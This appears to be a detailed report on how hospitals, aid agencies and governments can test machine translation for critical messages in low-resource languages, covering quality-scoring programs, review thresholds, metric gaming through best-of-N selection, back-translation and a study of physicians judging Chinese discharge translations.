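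Charities and local governments often use smaller models that they can download for free and adapt. Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested four of these on TICO-19 in 30 languages. They used spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, and treated scores below 20 as a sign of significant information loss. NLLB-200, a translation system that Meta built for small languages, did best, averaging 32.4 from English and 41.4 into English. An aid agency could therefore find such a system useful for reading incoming messages but be unable to trust it to translate the agency's replies. The best score from English into Tigrinya was only 16.8, and Ticona and Anastasopoulos recommend human translation for critical messages in languages with results this poor.

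Some of the study's individual figures are hard to believe. NLLB-200 scores 5.6 for Latin American Spanish, where another model scores 46.8, yet it scores 45.0 for Nigerian Fulfulde, which has far less text to learn from. In four languages, the paper also gives NLLB-200 identical values on two different metrics. These look like faults in the testing or the tables, so a deployer should not accept or reject a system based on this study's figure for a single language.

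Robinson (2025), in *Take Shelter, Zanmi*, is more hopeful about cyclone warnings, having found that commercial systems were promising for the languages of threatened communities and that extra training on the same kind of text helped. Ortega and Church also cite a system for Irish that improved by 27 BLEU points on COVID-19 text after its developers added 5,000 high-quality translations. Few small languages have that many good translations of emergency messages, but a government that expects a cyclone every year could pay for them.

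**A translated warning can keep its facts but lose its urgency**, for example if "immediately" becomes a word closer to "soon". Ticona and Anastasopoulos had a language model write disaster scenarios, selected 100, and translated them into 29 languages with a small version of NLLB-200. Two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi then rated the scenarios, half in English and half in translation, on a six-level scale from not urgent to critical.

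The ratings mostly agreed, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. A few scenarios were rated critical in English but not urgent in translation. But one person rated the English version of each scenario and another rated the translation, so a difference could come from the raters rather than the wording. The result is reassuring for these four languages, but nobody rated the Amharic or Tigrinya versions, where the translations were likely to be worse.

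Software that sorts messages by urgency did much worse. Llama 3.2, a small language model, rated a gas leak critical in English and Indonesian, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. In 16 of the 30 languages, it gave no usable rating for at least a fifth of the scenarios. An emergency office should not let a model like this decide which foreign-language messages its staff read first.

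### Testing the system on the deployer's own texts

The deployer should first find out which variety, script and spelling its readers use. "Kurdish" isn't specific enough, because Kurmanji and Sorani are different varieties, usually written in different scripts. A clinic can ask patients or a community organisation, and should then check which variety the product's language setting refers to.

The deployer can then look for published results, which should cover translation into the readers' language if that is what it needs. The best evidence is a count, made by human judges, of the harmful errors that the same version of the system made on the same kind of text. If the deployer can find only a BLEU score on encyclopedia articles, a very low score is a good reason to give up early, but a high score justifies no more than paying for a test.

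The deployer should test the system on complete documents from its own files, because errors cluster and isolated sentences may miss the clusters. A translator should write reference translations without seeing the machine's output, and people who read both languages should then compare that output with the English. Ortega and Church suggest three to five native or near-native evaluators, with a minimum of one. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* notes that professional translation commonly takes several days, so a hospital should order the test well before it needs the system.

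The deployer can also check the set-up by having the system translate the same documents into a language that someone on the staff reads well, such as Spanish. If the Spanish is nonsense, the set-up is probably at fault, and the Tigrinya result doesn't show whether the system can handle Tigrinya.

A small test can expose a bad system but cannot prove that a system is safe. If 8% of sentences contain a serious error, and errors occur independently, the chance of finding none in 50 sentences is only 1.5%. If the rate is 2%, a tester needs about 150 sentences to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even if a tester finds no serious errors in 300 sentences, the rate could still be 1%, which would put a serious error in about 18% of 20-sentence documents. A clean result is weaker evidence if errors cluster.

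The deployer should also write a separate set of sentences designed to cause errors, with negations, doses, idioms and units. Nigatu and colleagues found "5 pounds" translated as "5 kilograms" in a warning about weight gain. The deployer should leave the results from this set out of the error rate, because the sentences are harder than ordinary text.

Any of these results should stop the deployer from publishing the system's output unchecked:

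- Nobody can be found who is able to judge the output. Ortega and Church argue that, outside a crisis, it is best not to deploy a system that speakers cannot verify.
- The output is in the wrong language, or in a variety that the intended readers don't understand.
- The test on ordinary documents turns up even one serious error.
- The system keeps mistranslating a term that the documents need, such as "antibiotic".

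Stopping after one serious error is reasonable, though it may seem harsh. If one serious error in 300 sentences is typical, about 6% of 20-sentence documents would contain one, and the true rate could easily be several times higher. The rule will rarely affect a notice of a library's opening hours, and an evacuation order may still have to go out even if the rule would block it.

Rewording the English is unlikely to make a failing system usable. Nigatu and colleagues had a language model simplify the discharge sentences before translation, which reduced the share of high-risk errors in Amharic by 3.6 percentage points. Translating through Arabic reduced it by 6.8 points in Tigrinya. Neither method supplied the missing medical vocabulary, so "antibiotics" was still translated as "insecticide". The simplification also added errors, such as changing "stump" to the remaining part of a hand when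 the original didn't specify the limb.

A hospital that rejects unchecked output can still use the system for drafts if a qualified reviewer finds it quicker to correct them than to translate from scratch. It should not simply go back to English. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it, so most of these patients already get instructions they cannot read.

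If the system passes, the deployer should keep the sentences and references off the web, where a developer might train on them, and run the test again whenever the vendor changes the model.

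## Automatic quality scores

Testing a system on a few hundred sentences shows how often it makes mistakes, but not which sentences in a new leaflet are wrong. Quality estimation can score every new sentence within seconds, without a reference translation or someone who reads the target language. Before relying on the scores, a deployer needs to know whether they fall when a translation gets the meaning wrong, and whether this holds for the language it publishes in.

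### How a program scores a translation

COMET, a widely used family of scoring programs, starts with a multilingual encoder, a network trained on text in many languages. In the basic version that needs no reference, the encoder turns the source sentence into a vector s, which is a long list of numbers, and the translation into another vector, t. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, even in different languages. The program then joins four lists end to end:

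x = [s, t, s × t, |s − t|]

It multiplies and subtracts the vectors number by number, so the list of differences is close to zero wherever the source and the translation agree. A smaller network, the regressor, turns x into a single score. Developers train it on translations that people have rated, often from 0 to 100, by reducing the average squared gap between its scores and the ratings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 63,000 such ratings of news translations into 13 African languages in *SSA-COMET*.

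The regressor learns what raters penalised in its training examples. If few of those examples contain a wrong dose, it is unlikely to learn that a wrong dose is serious.

A single score also doesn't show where the problem is. xCOMET, a later model in the family, marks the words it predicts are wrong, labels each error by severity, and gives an overall score. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports how well scoring programs located errors in a contest run by the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). On a scale where 100 means marking the same characters as a human rater with the same severity, the larger version of xCOMET averaged 12.6. The best entry, Google's GemSpanEval (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*), averaged 13.5. A second human rater averaged 47.5 on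 the 14 language pairs that had one. Marked words may be worth a look, but a lack of marks is poor evidence that a sentence is right.

A general-purpose language model can also score translations. GEMBA, the best-known method, prompts the model to score a translation against its source. A successor, GEMBA-MQM, prompts the model to list errors and computes the score from that list. The usual formula deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error, so a wrong dose lowers the score as much as five clumsy phrases. A deployer who uses this method should therefore check the major errors separately, as well as the total.

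### From a score to a decision

A score of 85 does not mean that a sentence has an 85% chance of being right. Some scoring models are harsh. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026), for example, found language models overly critical of Chinese–English translations. The deployer has to find out what the scores mean for its own texts.

*ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a way to compare thresholds for automatic quality scores. Qualified reviewers label a sample of the deployer's translated sentences as faulty or sound, and the program scores the same sentences. For each possible threshold, the deployer counts the missed errors (faulty sentences that score above it) and the false alarms (sound sentences that score below it).

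Suppose a hospital labels 500 sentences from its discharge sheets and finds a serious error in 40 of them. That is 8%, the rate for the 2019 Chinese translations. The counts in this table are invented:

| Review sentences scoring below | Sentences reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | 20-sentence documents with a missed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 81% |
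| 60 | 26 | 12 | 28 | 14 | 68% |
| 75 | 80 | 22 | 18 | 58 | 52% |
| 85 | 190 | 32 | 8 | 158 | 28% |
| 95 | 360 | 38 | 2 | 322 | 8% |

The last column assumes that reviewers correct every error they see and that errors occur independently. If the hospital can review only 16% of its sentences, it would set the threshold at 75 and leave 3.6 faulty sentences in every 100. If it will accept at most two per 100, it needs a threshold of 85 and must review 38% of its sentences. Even reviewing 72% would leave a serious error in about one document in 12.

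The savings are smaller still if reviewers need to read whole documents. If low scores were spread evenly, a threshold of 75 would flag at least one sentence in about 97% of 20-sentence documents. The hospital might as well have every discharge sheet reviewed and use the scores to show reviewers where to start.

The imaginary program in the table is about as good as real ones. Given one faulty and one sound sentence picked at random, it gives the faulty one the worse score about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Garland and Berger measured this rate for several programs on translations from a 2023 contest. GEMBA-MQM's rate was 83% on the output of a weak English–German system but only 69% on GPT-4's. The rate for Google's MetricX-23-QE fell from 81% on a weak Chinese–English system to 72% on a strong one. A threshold that worked for last year's translation system may therefore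 miss more of a better system's errors, so the hospital should repeat the labelling when it upgrades.

Forty errors is also a small sample. At a threshold of 95 the program missed 2 of the 40, but the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. If only 1% of sentences had serious errors, the hospital would have to label about 4,000 to find 40. It should choose the threshold on one part of the sample and count misses on the rest, because a threshold will look better on the sentences used to choose it.

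In *Pterodactyl*, a paper on their entry to the 2026 WMT contest, Garland and Berger (2026) add that a threshold is safer if moving it slightly makes little difference. They could not be sure that their best threshold for 2025 would suit the new data, so they preferred a system that did well across a broad range of thresholds to one that did slightly better at its best but only within a narrow range.

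The hospital also needs a separate threshold for each language. *XQ-MEval* (2026) built sets of translations with matched quality in different languages and found that scoring programs scored them differently depending on the language. A threshold of 85 might therefore be stricter in Spanish than in Somali, or the reverse.

### Ranking systems and judging a sentence

Scoring programs are much better at showing which of two translation systems is better overall than at judging a single sentence, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many sentences. If a program's scores are typically off by 20 points on one sentence, the average over 400 sentences will typically be off by 1 point (20/√400), provided the mistakes are independent. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as scoring one system's style too high.

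The 2025 WMT contest measured both abilities. The system column in the table shows how well each program agreed with people about which translation systems were better. The passage column shows how often it agreed with a human rater about two translations of the same passage, including pairs the rater scored equally. Raters scored about a fifth of the pairs equally, so picking a winner at random in every pair would score about 0.40.

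| Scoring program | Compares the output with | Systems | Single passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | source | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Claude 4 | source | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GEMBA-V2 | source | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| COMETKiwi | source | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| chrF | reference | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Control model | nothing | 0.57 | 0.49 |

GPT-4.1 was the best entry at comparing translation systems, but on single passages it did worse than chrF, which only counts the character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. A deployer can't use chrF on new text because there is no reference to compare against. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain why such simple methods did so well. They note that the contest used longer and harder passages than in earlier years, so automatic scores may work better on short, plain notices than these results suggest.

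*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) summarises a study with a similar gap, in which several judges ranked systems with 83–88% accuracy but were only about 51–55% accurate on single segments. *TQLite* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did well on single segments but lagged behind other models at ranking systems.

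A deployer can therefore use scores to shortlist translation systems, possibly without sending patients' text to an outside company. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which an organisation can run on its own machines, were highly competitive at ranking systems. The deployer would still need people to test the system it chose.

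Newer results on single translations are mixed. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four language models with human raters, including on a set covering 70 language pairs. On some tasks the models agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another, but in most settings agreement was too low to be reliable. None of the four is among the strongest models available now.

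*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Scores from its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, correlated with native speakers' ratings at above 0.86 in French and Indonesian and at least 0.73 in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). COMET and chrF++ reached only 0.27 to 0.62 with the same ratings. A good recent judge may therefore be much better than the 2025 contest suggests, at least in languages it handles well. But a judge can achieve a high correlation largely by separating good translations from terrible ones, and a hospital also needs to find the one reversed instruction in an otherwise good text.

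### Agreement in low-resource languages

Scoring programs learn from human ratings, which are scarce for low-resource languages. Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023, *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*) worked around this in AfriCOMET by combining an encoder trained on African languages with ratings of translations in other languages. Li and colleagues later trained SSA-COMET on ratings for African languages as well. The table shows how closely each program's ranking of translations matched the human ranking when the program had no reference translation. The last column shows the agreement between two human raters on a separate sample, so it is only a rough guide to what is achievable.

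| Target language | AfriCOMET | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amharic | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Hausa | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Luo | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Wolof | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 means that the program puts roughly 70% of pairs of translations in the right order. SSA-COMET's correlation for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, is 0.24, so it would order about 58% of pairs correctly, which is little better than chance. Li and colleagues think the correlation is low because the encoder's training text contained no Emakhuwa. A deployer can check for this problem without knowing the language, because developers usually list the languages in an encoder's training text.

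Translations are easier to sort when their quality varies widely, and translations into Wolof were often poor. The high figures for Luo and Wolof therefore don't mean that scores are safer there than in Hausa. When most translations are decent, even people disagree about which are worse. Zulu translations were generally better, and agreement between the two Zulu raters was only 0.11, so Li and colleagues left Zulu out of the test.

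Rated examples in the language make a language model's scores much more accurate. Li and colleagues gave Gemini and the other language models five rated translations before asking for scores, and the models did significantly worse without them. In the WMT contest, most programs' scores had correlations below 0.4 with a set of these African ratings, and around 0.1 for Emakhuwa. A clinic that wants to use a language model as a judge should therefore have a reviewer rate at least a few translations for the prompt, and more to test the model's scores. Asking for more detail does not replace these ratings. When Li and colleagues also gave Gemini references, asking it to mark errors before scoring lowered its average correlation with human ratings from 0.63 to 0.59.

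A scoring program may also miss output in the wrong language or variety. In the WMT contest, some systems produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in the wrong script. Lavie and colleagues tested whether programs could pick out the translations that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. Their measure combines missed errors and false alarms, and 100% is perfect. For Bhojpuri, a second human rater reached 78%, Claude 4 reached 61% and GEMBA-V2 reached 25%. For Serbian, the figures were 86%, 73% and 29%.

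GEMBA-V2 scored higher on Egyptian Arabic, at 76%, but a control program that wasn't given the translations got the same result, because most of them were so bad that flagging nearly everything worked well. These figures also use the best possible threshold for each program, chosen using the human answers, so a deployer should expect worse results. Still, several programs did better than the second human rater on Icelandic and Russian.

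### What the scores miss

The control model in the contest table was not given the source text, yet on single passages its scores agreed with human ratings about as often as those of GPT-4.1 and COMETKiwi. Clumsy translations are often inaccurate too, so a program can predict ratings fairly well without checking the meaning. This pattern fails when a pharmacy label reads fluently but gives the wrong dose.

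Fluent text that the system invented can therefore get a high score. Lavie and colleagues describe CoDrift, a test set of translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. A translated discharge sheet with four correct instructions and a plausible but invented fifth could also score highly.

Automatic scores are also weak at detecting small changes with large consequences. Changing "500 mg" to "50 mg", or dropping "not", alters only one or two tokens. The vectors for the right and wrong versions may be very close, and the regressor can separate them only if raters penalized such errors heavily in its training data. A language model that reads both texts may do better, but it can still overlook missing words. Almaghout and colleagues measured how well raters' marks for omissions overlapped, on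 a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.36 between two people, and between 0.06 and 0.30 when each of four models was compared with people.

Some researchers now test for errors that change the meaning, but mostly in well-served languages. *How Small Can You Go?*, which studies very small models that could run on a phone, covers only English to German. A deployer should run its own test. A bilingual reviewer can take 50 correct translations and change one thing in each, such as a dose, a negation or the side of the body. If the altered sentences still score above the threshold, the threshold does not filter out these errors. A simple program that compares numerals in the source and translation will catch 500 becoming 50, but not "twice" becoming "once".

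This test needs someone who knows the language. For *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger had no rated translations into Northern Sámi and neither of them speaks it, so they made faulty examples by adding and deleting random words, inserting source text and altering punctuation. They acknowledge that these examples were not as good as real data. A program that recognises text damaged in these ways may still accept a well-formed sentence with the opposite meaning.

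Some failures would surprise a deployer who thought the score measured accuracy. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) included empty strings in their test set, and some programs gave them unexpected scores. Another test set in the WMT contest paired translations that differed only in the gender given to a worker, which the source didn't specify. Every program tested scored the two versions differently on average, usually favouring the masculine one. The gap was under 4% for some programs and over 100% for one.

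A judge trained on the same web pages as the translator may also accept "insecticide" for "antibiotic". The overlap was complete in an entry called UvA-MT, which used the same model to translate text and to score the translation, with the probability the model gave to the words as the measure of quality. Such a score can flag words the model was unsure of, but not mistakes it made confidently. Choosing a judge from a different company helps only partly, because companies often train on the same public text, and a small language may have little other text to train on.

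### When a system is tuned to the score

Some translation systems produce several candidate translations and publish the one with the highest score. This usually improves the translation, but by less than the rise in score suggests. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the scoring program overrated it, and choosing the highest score selects for both.

Suppose the candidates for a sentence vary in true quality with a standard deviation of σ_Q, and the program adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ_E. If both follow a bell curve, the average gains are related as follows:

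gain in quality = gain in score × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

If quality and random scoring error both have a standard deviation of 5 points, choosing the best of 10 candidates raises the score by about 11 points and the quality by about 5. Choosing the best of 100 raises them by about 18 and 9, so the score overstates quality by more when there are more candidates. Real scoring errors aren't purely random, and a system trained to raise its score can learn to produce whatever the scoring program consistently overrates, such as smooth but vague wording. Quality may then stop improving or fall.

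*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that select their output this way, and that human evaluation will replace it. Lavie and colleagues measured the effect by leaving out the translation systems that developers might have tuned to a metric. COMET-22's agreement with people about which systems were better rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. Agreement rose even more for the control model that sees only the output, from 0.57 to 0.68, although developers had little reason to tune a system to it. The control model shares an encoder and some training data with COMET-22, so tuning to one metric can probably also inflate scores from related models.

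Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any metric used to train it. A hospital buying a translation product should ask the vendor which scores it used for training and for selecting output, and should check the product with an unrelated method. If the vendor used COMET, another version of COMET would be a poor choice for that check.

Staff can cause the same problem without training anything. Suppose a clinic lets employees regenerate a translation until it scores above 85, and a faulty translation has a 10% chance of passing each time. Over five independent attempts, the chance that a faulty version passes is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). The clinic should limit the number of attempts and send sentences that keep failing to a reviewer. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the sentences that passed, because otherwise nobody will see the errors that received high scores.

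## Translating the output back, and whether it helps people decide

The deployer has to take a quality score on trust, but staff can read a back-translation and compare it with the original. Most translation programs can produce one with a single click. Carpuat and colleagues note that people use back-translation to judge output in languages they don't understand, and that it can mislead them about quality.

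### From questionnaires to translation software

Psychologists made back-translation popular because they needed the same questionnaire in several languages and often couldn't read all of them. One person translates the English questionnaire, and a second person, who has not seen the original, translates it back. The researcher compares the two English versions and treats differences as signs of error. *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) tested the idea with 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam. Back-translation became the usual check in some fields. *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool* (Tyupa, 2011) cites a survey in which 38 of 47 nursing studies that translated questionnaires and similar instruments had used it.

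Brislin was more careful than this popularity suggests. Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, describes three reasons he gave why the English versions could match even though the translation was poor:

- Both translators may pair words that are not really equivalent, such as "amigo" and "friend".
- The second translator may work out what a poor translation was supposed to mean.
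- The first translator may keep the grammar of the original, which is easy to turn back into English but useless to someone who reads only the other language.

Software can fail in the same ways. If a system has learned to pair "antibiotic" with the Tigrinya word for "insecticide", it may translate that word back as "antibiotic", and the English reader will see nothing wrong.

Besides comparing two English texts, Brislin had bilingual people compare the translation directly with the original, asked readers questions about the passages, and had volunteers follow translated instructions for making a picture out of coloured paper. Coulthard notes that later researchers rarely used the questions or the picture task. They mostly kept the comparison of English texts, the part a researcher could do without knowing the other language.

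### Why a clean round trip proves little

*Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives two examples from Babelfish, a free online translator of the time. Babelfish turned "Select this link to look at our home page" into acceptable Italian, but its translation back into English began "Selections this connection". A web designer relying on the round trip would have rejected a usable translation. Babelfish also turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", then translated that back as "tit for tat", which hid the error. Even a round trip through two good human translators would rarely reproduce the original word for word, so staff always have to decide which differences matter.

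Somers tested whether these accidents average out over a longer text. Five free systems translated four texts of about 100 sentences each and then translated them back. He used BLEU to score both the outward translations and the round trips. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.04, so a good round trip was almost no evidence of a good outward translation. In a second test, he compared three easy texts with three hard ones. The outward translations of the hard texts were worse, but their round trips scored about as well as those of the easy texts. When the systems could not analyse a sentence, they translated it word by word, and reversing that process restored most of the original words.

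Somers concluded that round trips were good for "absolutely nothing", but his results do not justify so strong a claim. A different measure of word overlap gave correlations of 0.61 and 0.59 in the two tests. He acknowledged that both measures reward matching words even when the sentence is nonsense, and that human judges might have reached a different result. Using several translation systems does not seem to solve the problem. Van Zaanen and Zwarts, in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, combined several to reduce the effect of any one system's mistakes, and still found that round trips could not measure translation quality.

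Those systems are long out of date. Current ones rarely translate word by word, but they can hide errors in another way, by turning a garbled translation back into the usual English phrase.

### Who or what should translate it back

Translating the output back with the same system is the most convenient choice but usually the worst, because the system may turn a wrong word back into the original one and hide the mistake. A system from another company is less likely to make the same wrong match between words, though it may have been trained on some of the same text.

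A weak system for translating the output back adds errors of its own, but a strong one may repair errors in the output that it should have left visible. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, planned to deal with this in their experiment by telling human back-translators to document the text without improving it. A deployer could give a language model the same instruction, but would have to test whether the model follows it. The deployer should also start a new session, because a model that still has the original English in the conversation can copy it.

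People miss errors too. Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, compared the problems found through human back-translation of a European quality-of-life survey with those native speakers found by checking the actual translations. Back-translation found some real problems but missed many others and raised quite a few false alarms. Additional people who compared the same pairs of texts did not consistently notice the same faults.

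Behr and Hanke give an example of each outcome. In a question about charities, "campaigning" came back as "election campaigning", which exposed a real mistake. "Downhearted and depressed" came back as "low and depressed", which looked fine but hid a problem with the German word *depressiv*. "A club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", although there was nothing wrong with the German.

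A person who can translate the text back can usually compare it with the original instead, which is a more direct check. Coulthard, a medical translator who argues against back-translation, had two experienced translators work on a health questionnaire and then had a preliminary draft translated back. The back-translation revealed nothing new and missed many of the problems the translators had already discussed. Coulthard designed this test himself and it covered only one questionnaire, but Behr and Hanke also cite an experiment by Epstein and colleagues (2015) which found, according to its title, that an expert committee added value and back-translation did not. A deployer that can afford a qualified bilingual should normally pay them to review the translation, and use software for the back-translation.

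A deployer can measure how much error back-translation introduces. If a clinic has an old leaflet that a professional translated into Somali, it can machine-translate the Somali back into English. Since the Somali is sound, most of the faults in the English must come from the back-translation. The clinic should use a leaflet that has never been on the web with its English original.

### How much a flag is worth

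Suppose a machine translates 1,000 sentences and makes serious errors in 50 of them. Staff compare each original with its back-translation and flag any sentence whose meaning seems to have changed. They flag 40 of the 50 faulty sentences, but also 95 of the 950 good ones, because translating them back garbled them. These rates are assumed, and a deployer would have to measure its own.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
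| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious error | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No serious error | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The check exposes 80% of the serious errors, but only about 30% of the flags are real (40 of 135). Good sentences outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so even a 10% false alarm rate produces more flags than the errors do. If e is the share of sentences with serious errors, c the share of those errors that the check exposes, and f the share of good sentences that it wrongly flags, then:

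share of flags that are real = e × c / (e × c + (1 − e) × f)

With a poor return system that garbles 40% of good sentences, the share of flags that are real falls to about 10%. The share also falls when the translation improves. If only 10 sentences in 1,000 had serious errors and the other rates stayed the same, about 7% of flags would be real. Staff who keep finding false flags may stop taking flags seriously and miss errors that the back-translation had exposed.

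The 865 sentences without flags still contain 10 serious errors, a rate of about 1.2%, compared with 5% before the check. But if errors and flags occur independently from one sentence to the next, only about 5% of 20-sentence discharge sheets would have no flags after back-translation, and about 21% of those would still contain a serious error.

### Turning the comparison into questions

Comparing two similar paragraphs is tedious, and people can easily read past a changed number. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, describe a system that breaks the comparison into questions. It works in four steps:

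1. A language model lists the separate facts in the source sentence, and a second program discards any that contradict the sentence.
2. A language model uses the sentence and the remaining facts to write questions, about three per sentence on average.
3. The model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
4. The system compares the answers, and the user can see which ones differ.

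Suppose a label reads "one tablet twice a day" and the back-translation reads "two tablets once a day". The answer to "How many tablets should you take each time?" is "one" according to the label and "two" according to the back-translation. A pharmacist who doesn't know the target language can see at once that something may be wrong, and why it matters. The method resembles the comprehension questions that Brislin used in Guam.

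AskQE can also reduce the answers to a single score. It measures the similarity, D, between each pair of answers and averages over the N questions:

AskQE score = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N) / N

One version of D measures how many words the two answers share, so it can score a harmless change of wording lower than a tenfold error in dose. "500 mg" and "50 mg" share half their words, while "twice a day" and "two times daily" share none. Staff reading the answers would not make that mistake, which is a good reason to show them the table rather than the average.

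Ki and colleagues first planted errors in human translations of COVID-19 texts. On the word-overlap measure, translations with spelling mistakes averaged 0.815 and those with changes of meaning averaged 0.496. The gap almost disappeared on biomedical texts with errors that translation systems had made, where translations with no significant error averaged 0.736 and those with critical errors averaged 0.688.

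The team also simulated decisions to accept or reject these translations. The best version of AskQE matched the professional judgement 75.75% of the time, compared with about 60% to 64% for several quality scores. But a simple rule that rejected translations with five mismatched answers matched it 74.19% of the time. Since AskQE generated an average of only 3.4 questions per sentence, that rule must have accepted nearly everything. Most of the translations were evidently acceptable, so a program could do well on this test without finding many errors.

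AskQE depends on an accurate back-translation. Ki and colleagues argue that a good back-translation system is unlikely to mask errors and at worst will make the check too cautious. The Portuguese "tit for tat" example and the hidden errors Behr reported suggest that this is too optimistic. AskQE also struggled with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", which could matter when describing a symptom that should send a patient back to hospital. Its questions come from the source text, so an instruction invented at the end of a translation might not change any of the answers. Staff should read the full back-translation as well as the table.

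### Measuring whether people rely on the right translations

An accurate check can still fail to improve decisions if people ignore it or trust it too much. Researchers test this by asking people to accept or reject translations that bilingual experts have already judged for quality. The simplest measure is decision accuracy, the share of decisions that match the experts' judgement.

Confidence-weighted accuracy also considers how sure people were. For each of S sentences, a person gives a confidence, c, from 1 to 5. The score adds c/5 for a correct decision and subtracts c/5 for a wrong one, then takes the average:

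confidence-weighted accuracy = (1/S) × Σ (±c/5)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Someone who is always right but never confident scores 0.2, while someone who is right half the time, with full confidence when right and very little when wrong, scores 0.4. People therefore score higher if they can tell when they are right, which is useful if they ask for help when unsure. But sending out a dangerous translation lowers the score as much as holding back a good one, so a hospital should not treat the score as a measure of safety.

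Other measures compare people's decisions before and after they see the help. In this research, over-reliance means changing a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the help, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong decision despite it. Appropriate reliance means ending with a correct decision. These terms describe reliance on the help, not on the translation, so a person who decides to share a faulty translation both before and after seeing a warning counts as under-relying, even though a deployer would say they relied too much on the translation.

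### Physicians and discharge instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) ran the most relevant experiment for hospitals, reported in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. They recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from six real emergency department discharge notes, with Google's Chinese translations. For each sentence, the physicians decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence. Three bilingual physicians had already judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and had rated the clinical risk of each.

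Everyone first judged the sentences without help. Then 35 physicians saw them again with a back-translation, also by Google, and 30 saw them with a quality label from a version of COMET, one of the scoring programs described earlier. The best label meant the translation was consistent with the source, the middle one meant it kept most of the meaning, and the worst meant it missed significant parts.

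The quality labels raised the physicians' average confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2 to 19.6, on a scale where 100 means always being right and fully confident. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6. But physicians with back-translations did much better on the dangerous sentences, as this selection shows.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Correct with back-translation | Correct with quality label |
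| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs | life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | high | 94% | 53% |
| Draining a knee | high | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids | moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkiller that causes drowsiness | moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Painkillers to avoid | mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels help explain these differences. COMET gave its worst label to the life-threatening translation, and 80% of physicians who saw that label refused to use the translation. It gave both high-risk translations the middle label, and many physicians accepted them. Overall, 10 of the 13 inadequate translations received one of the two better labels. The gap between 94% and 53% therefore partly reflects COMET's misleading labels, and it does not measure how much back-translation helped compared with no assistance.

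Another possibility is that back-translation simply made the physicians more cautious. A physician who rejected nine in ten sentences at random would catch about 90% of the faulty translations but would decide correctly on only 47% of all 28 sentences. A high catch rate shows that physicians can detect bad translations only if they also accept good ones.

The overall result suggests that much of back-translation's effect was to make physicians more cautious about good translations as well as bad ones. Their overall score hardly changed, so any gain on inadequate translations must have come with a loss of similar size on adequate ones. As this explanation would predict, physicians with quality labels did better on adequate translations, and those with back-translations did better on inadequate ones.

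The back-translations gave physicians many reasons to doubt the translations. One sentence told a patient that they had been in hospital because they lost consciousness after getting an IV. The back-translation read "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection", but COMET rated the Chinese consistent with the source. A careful physician might reject that translation because of the back-translated English, even if the Chinese was fine.

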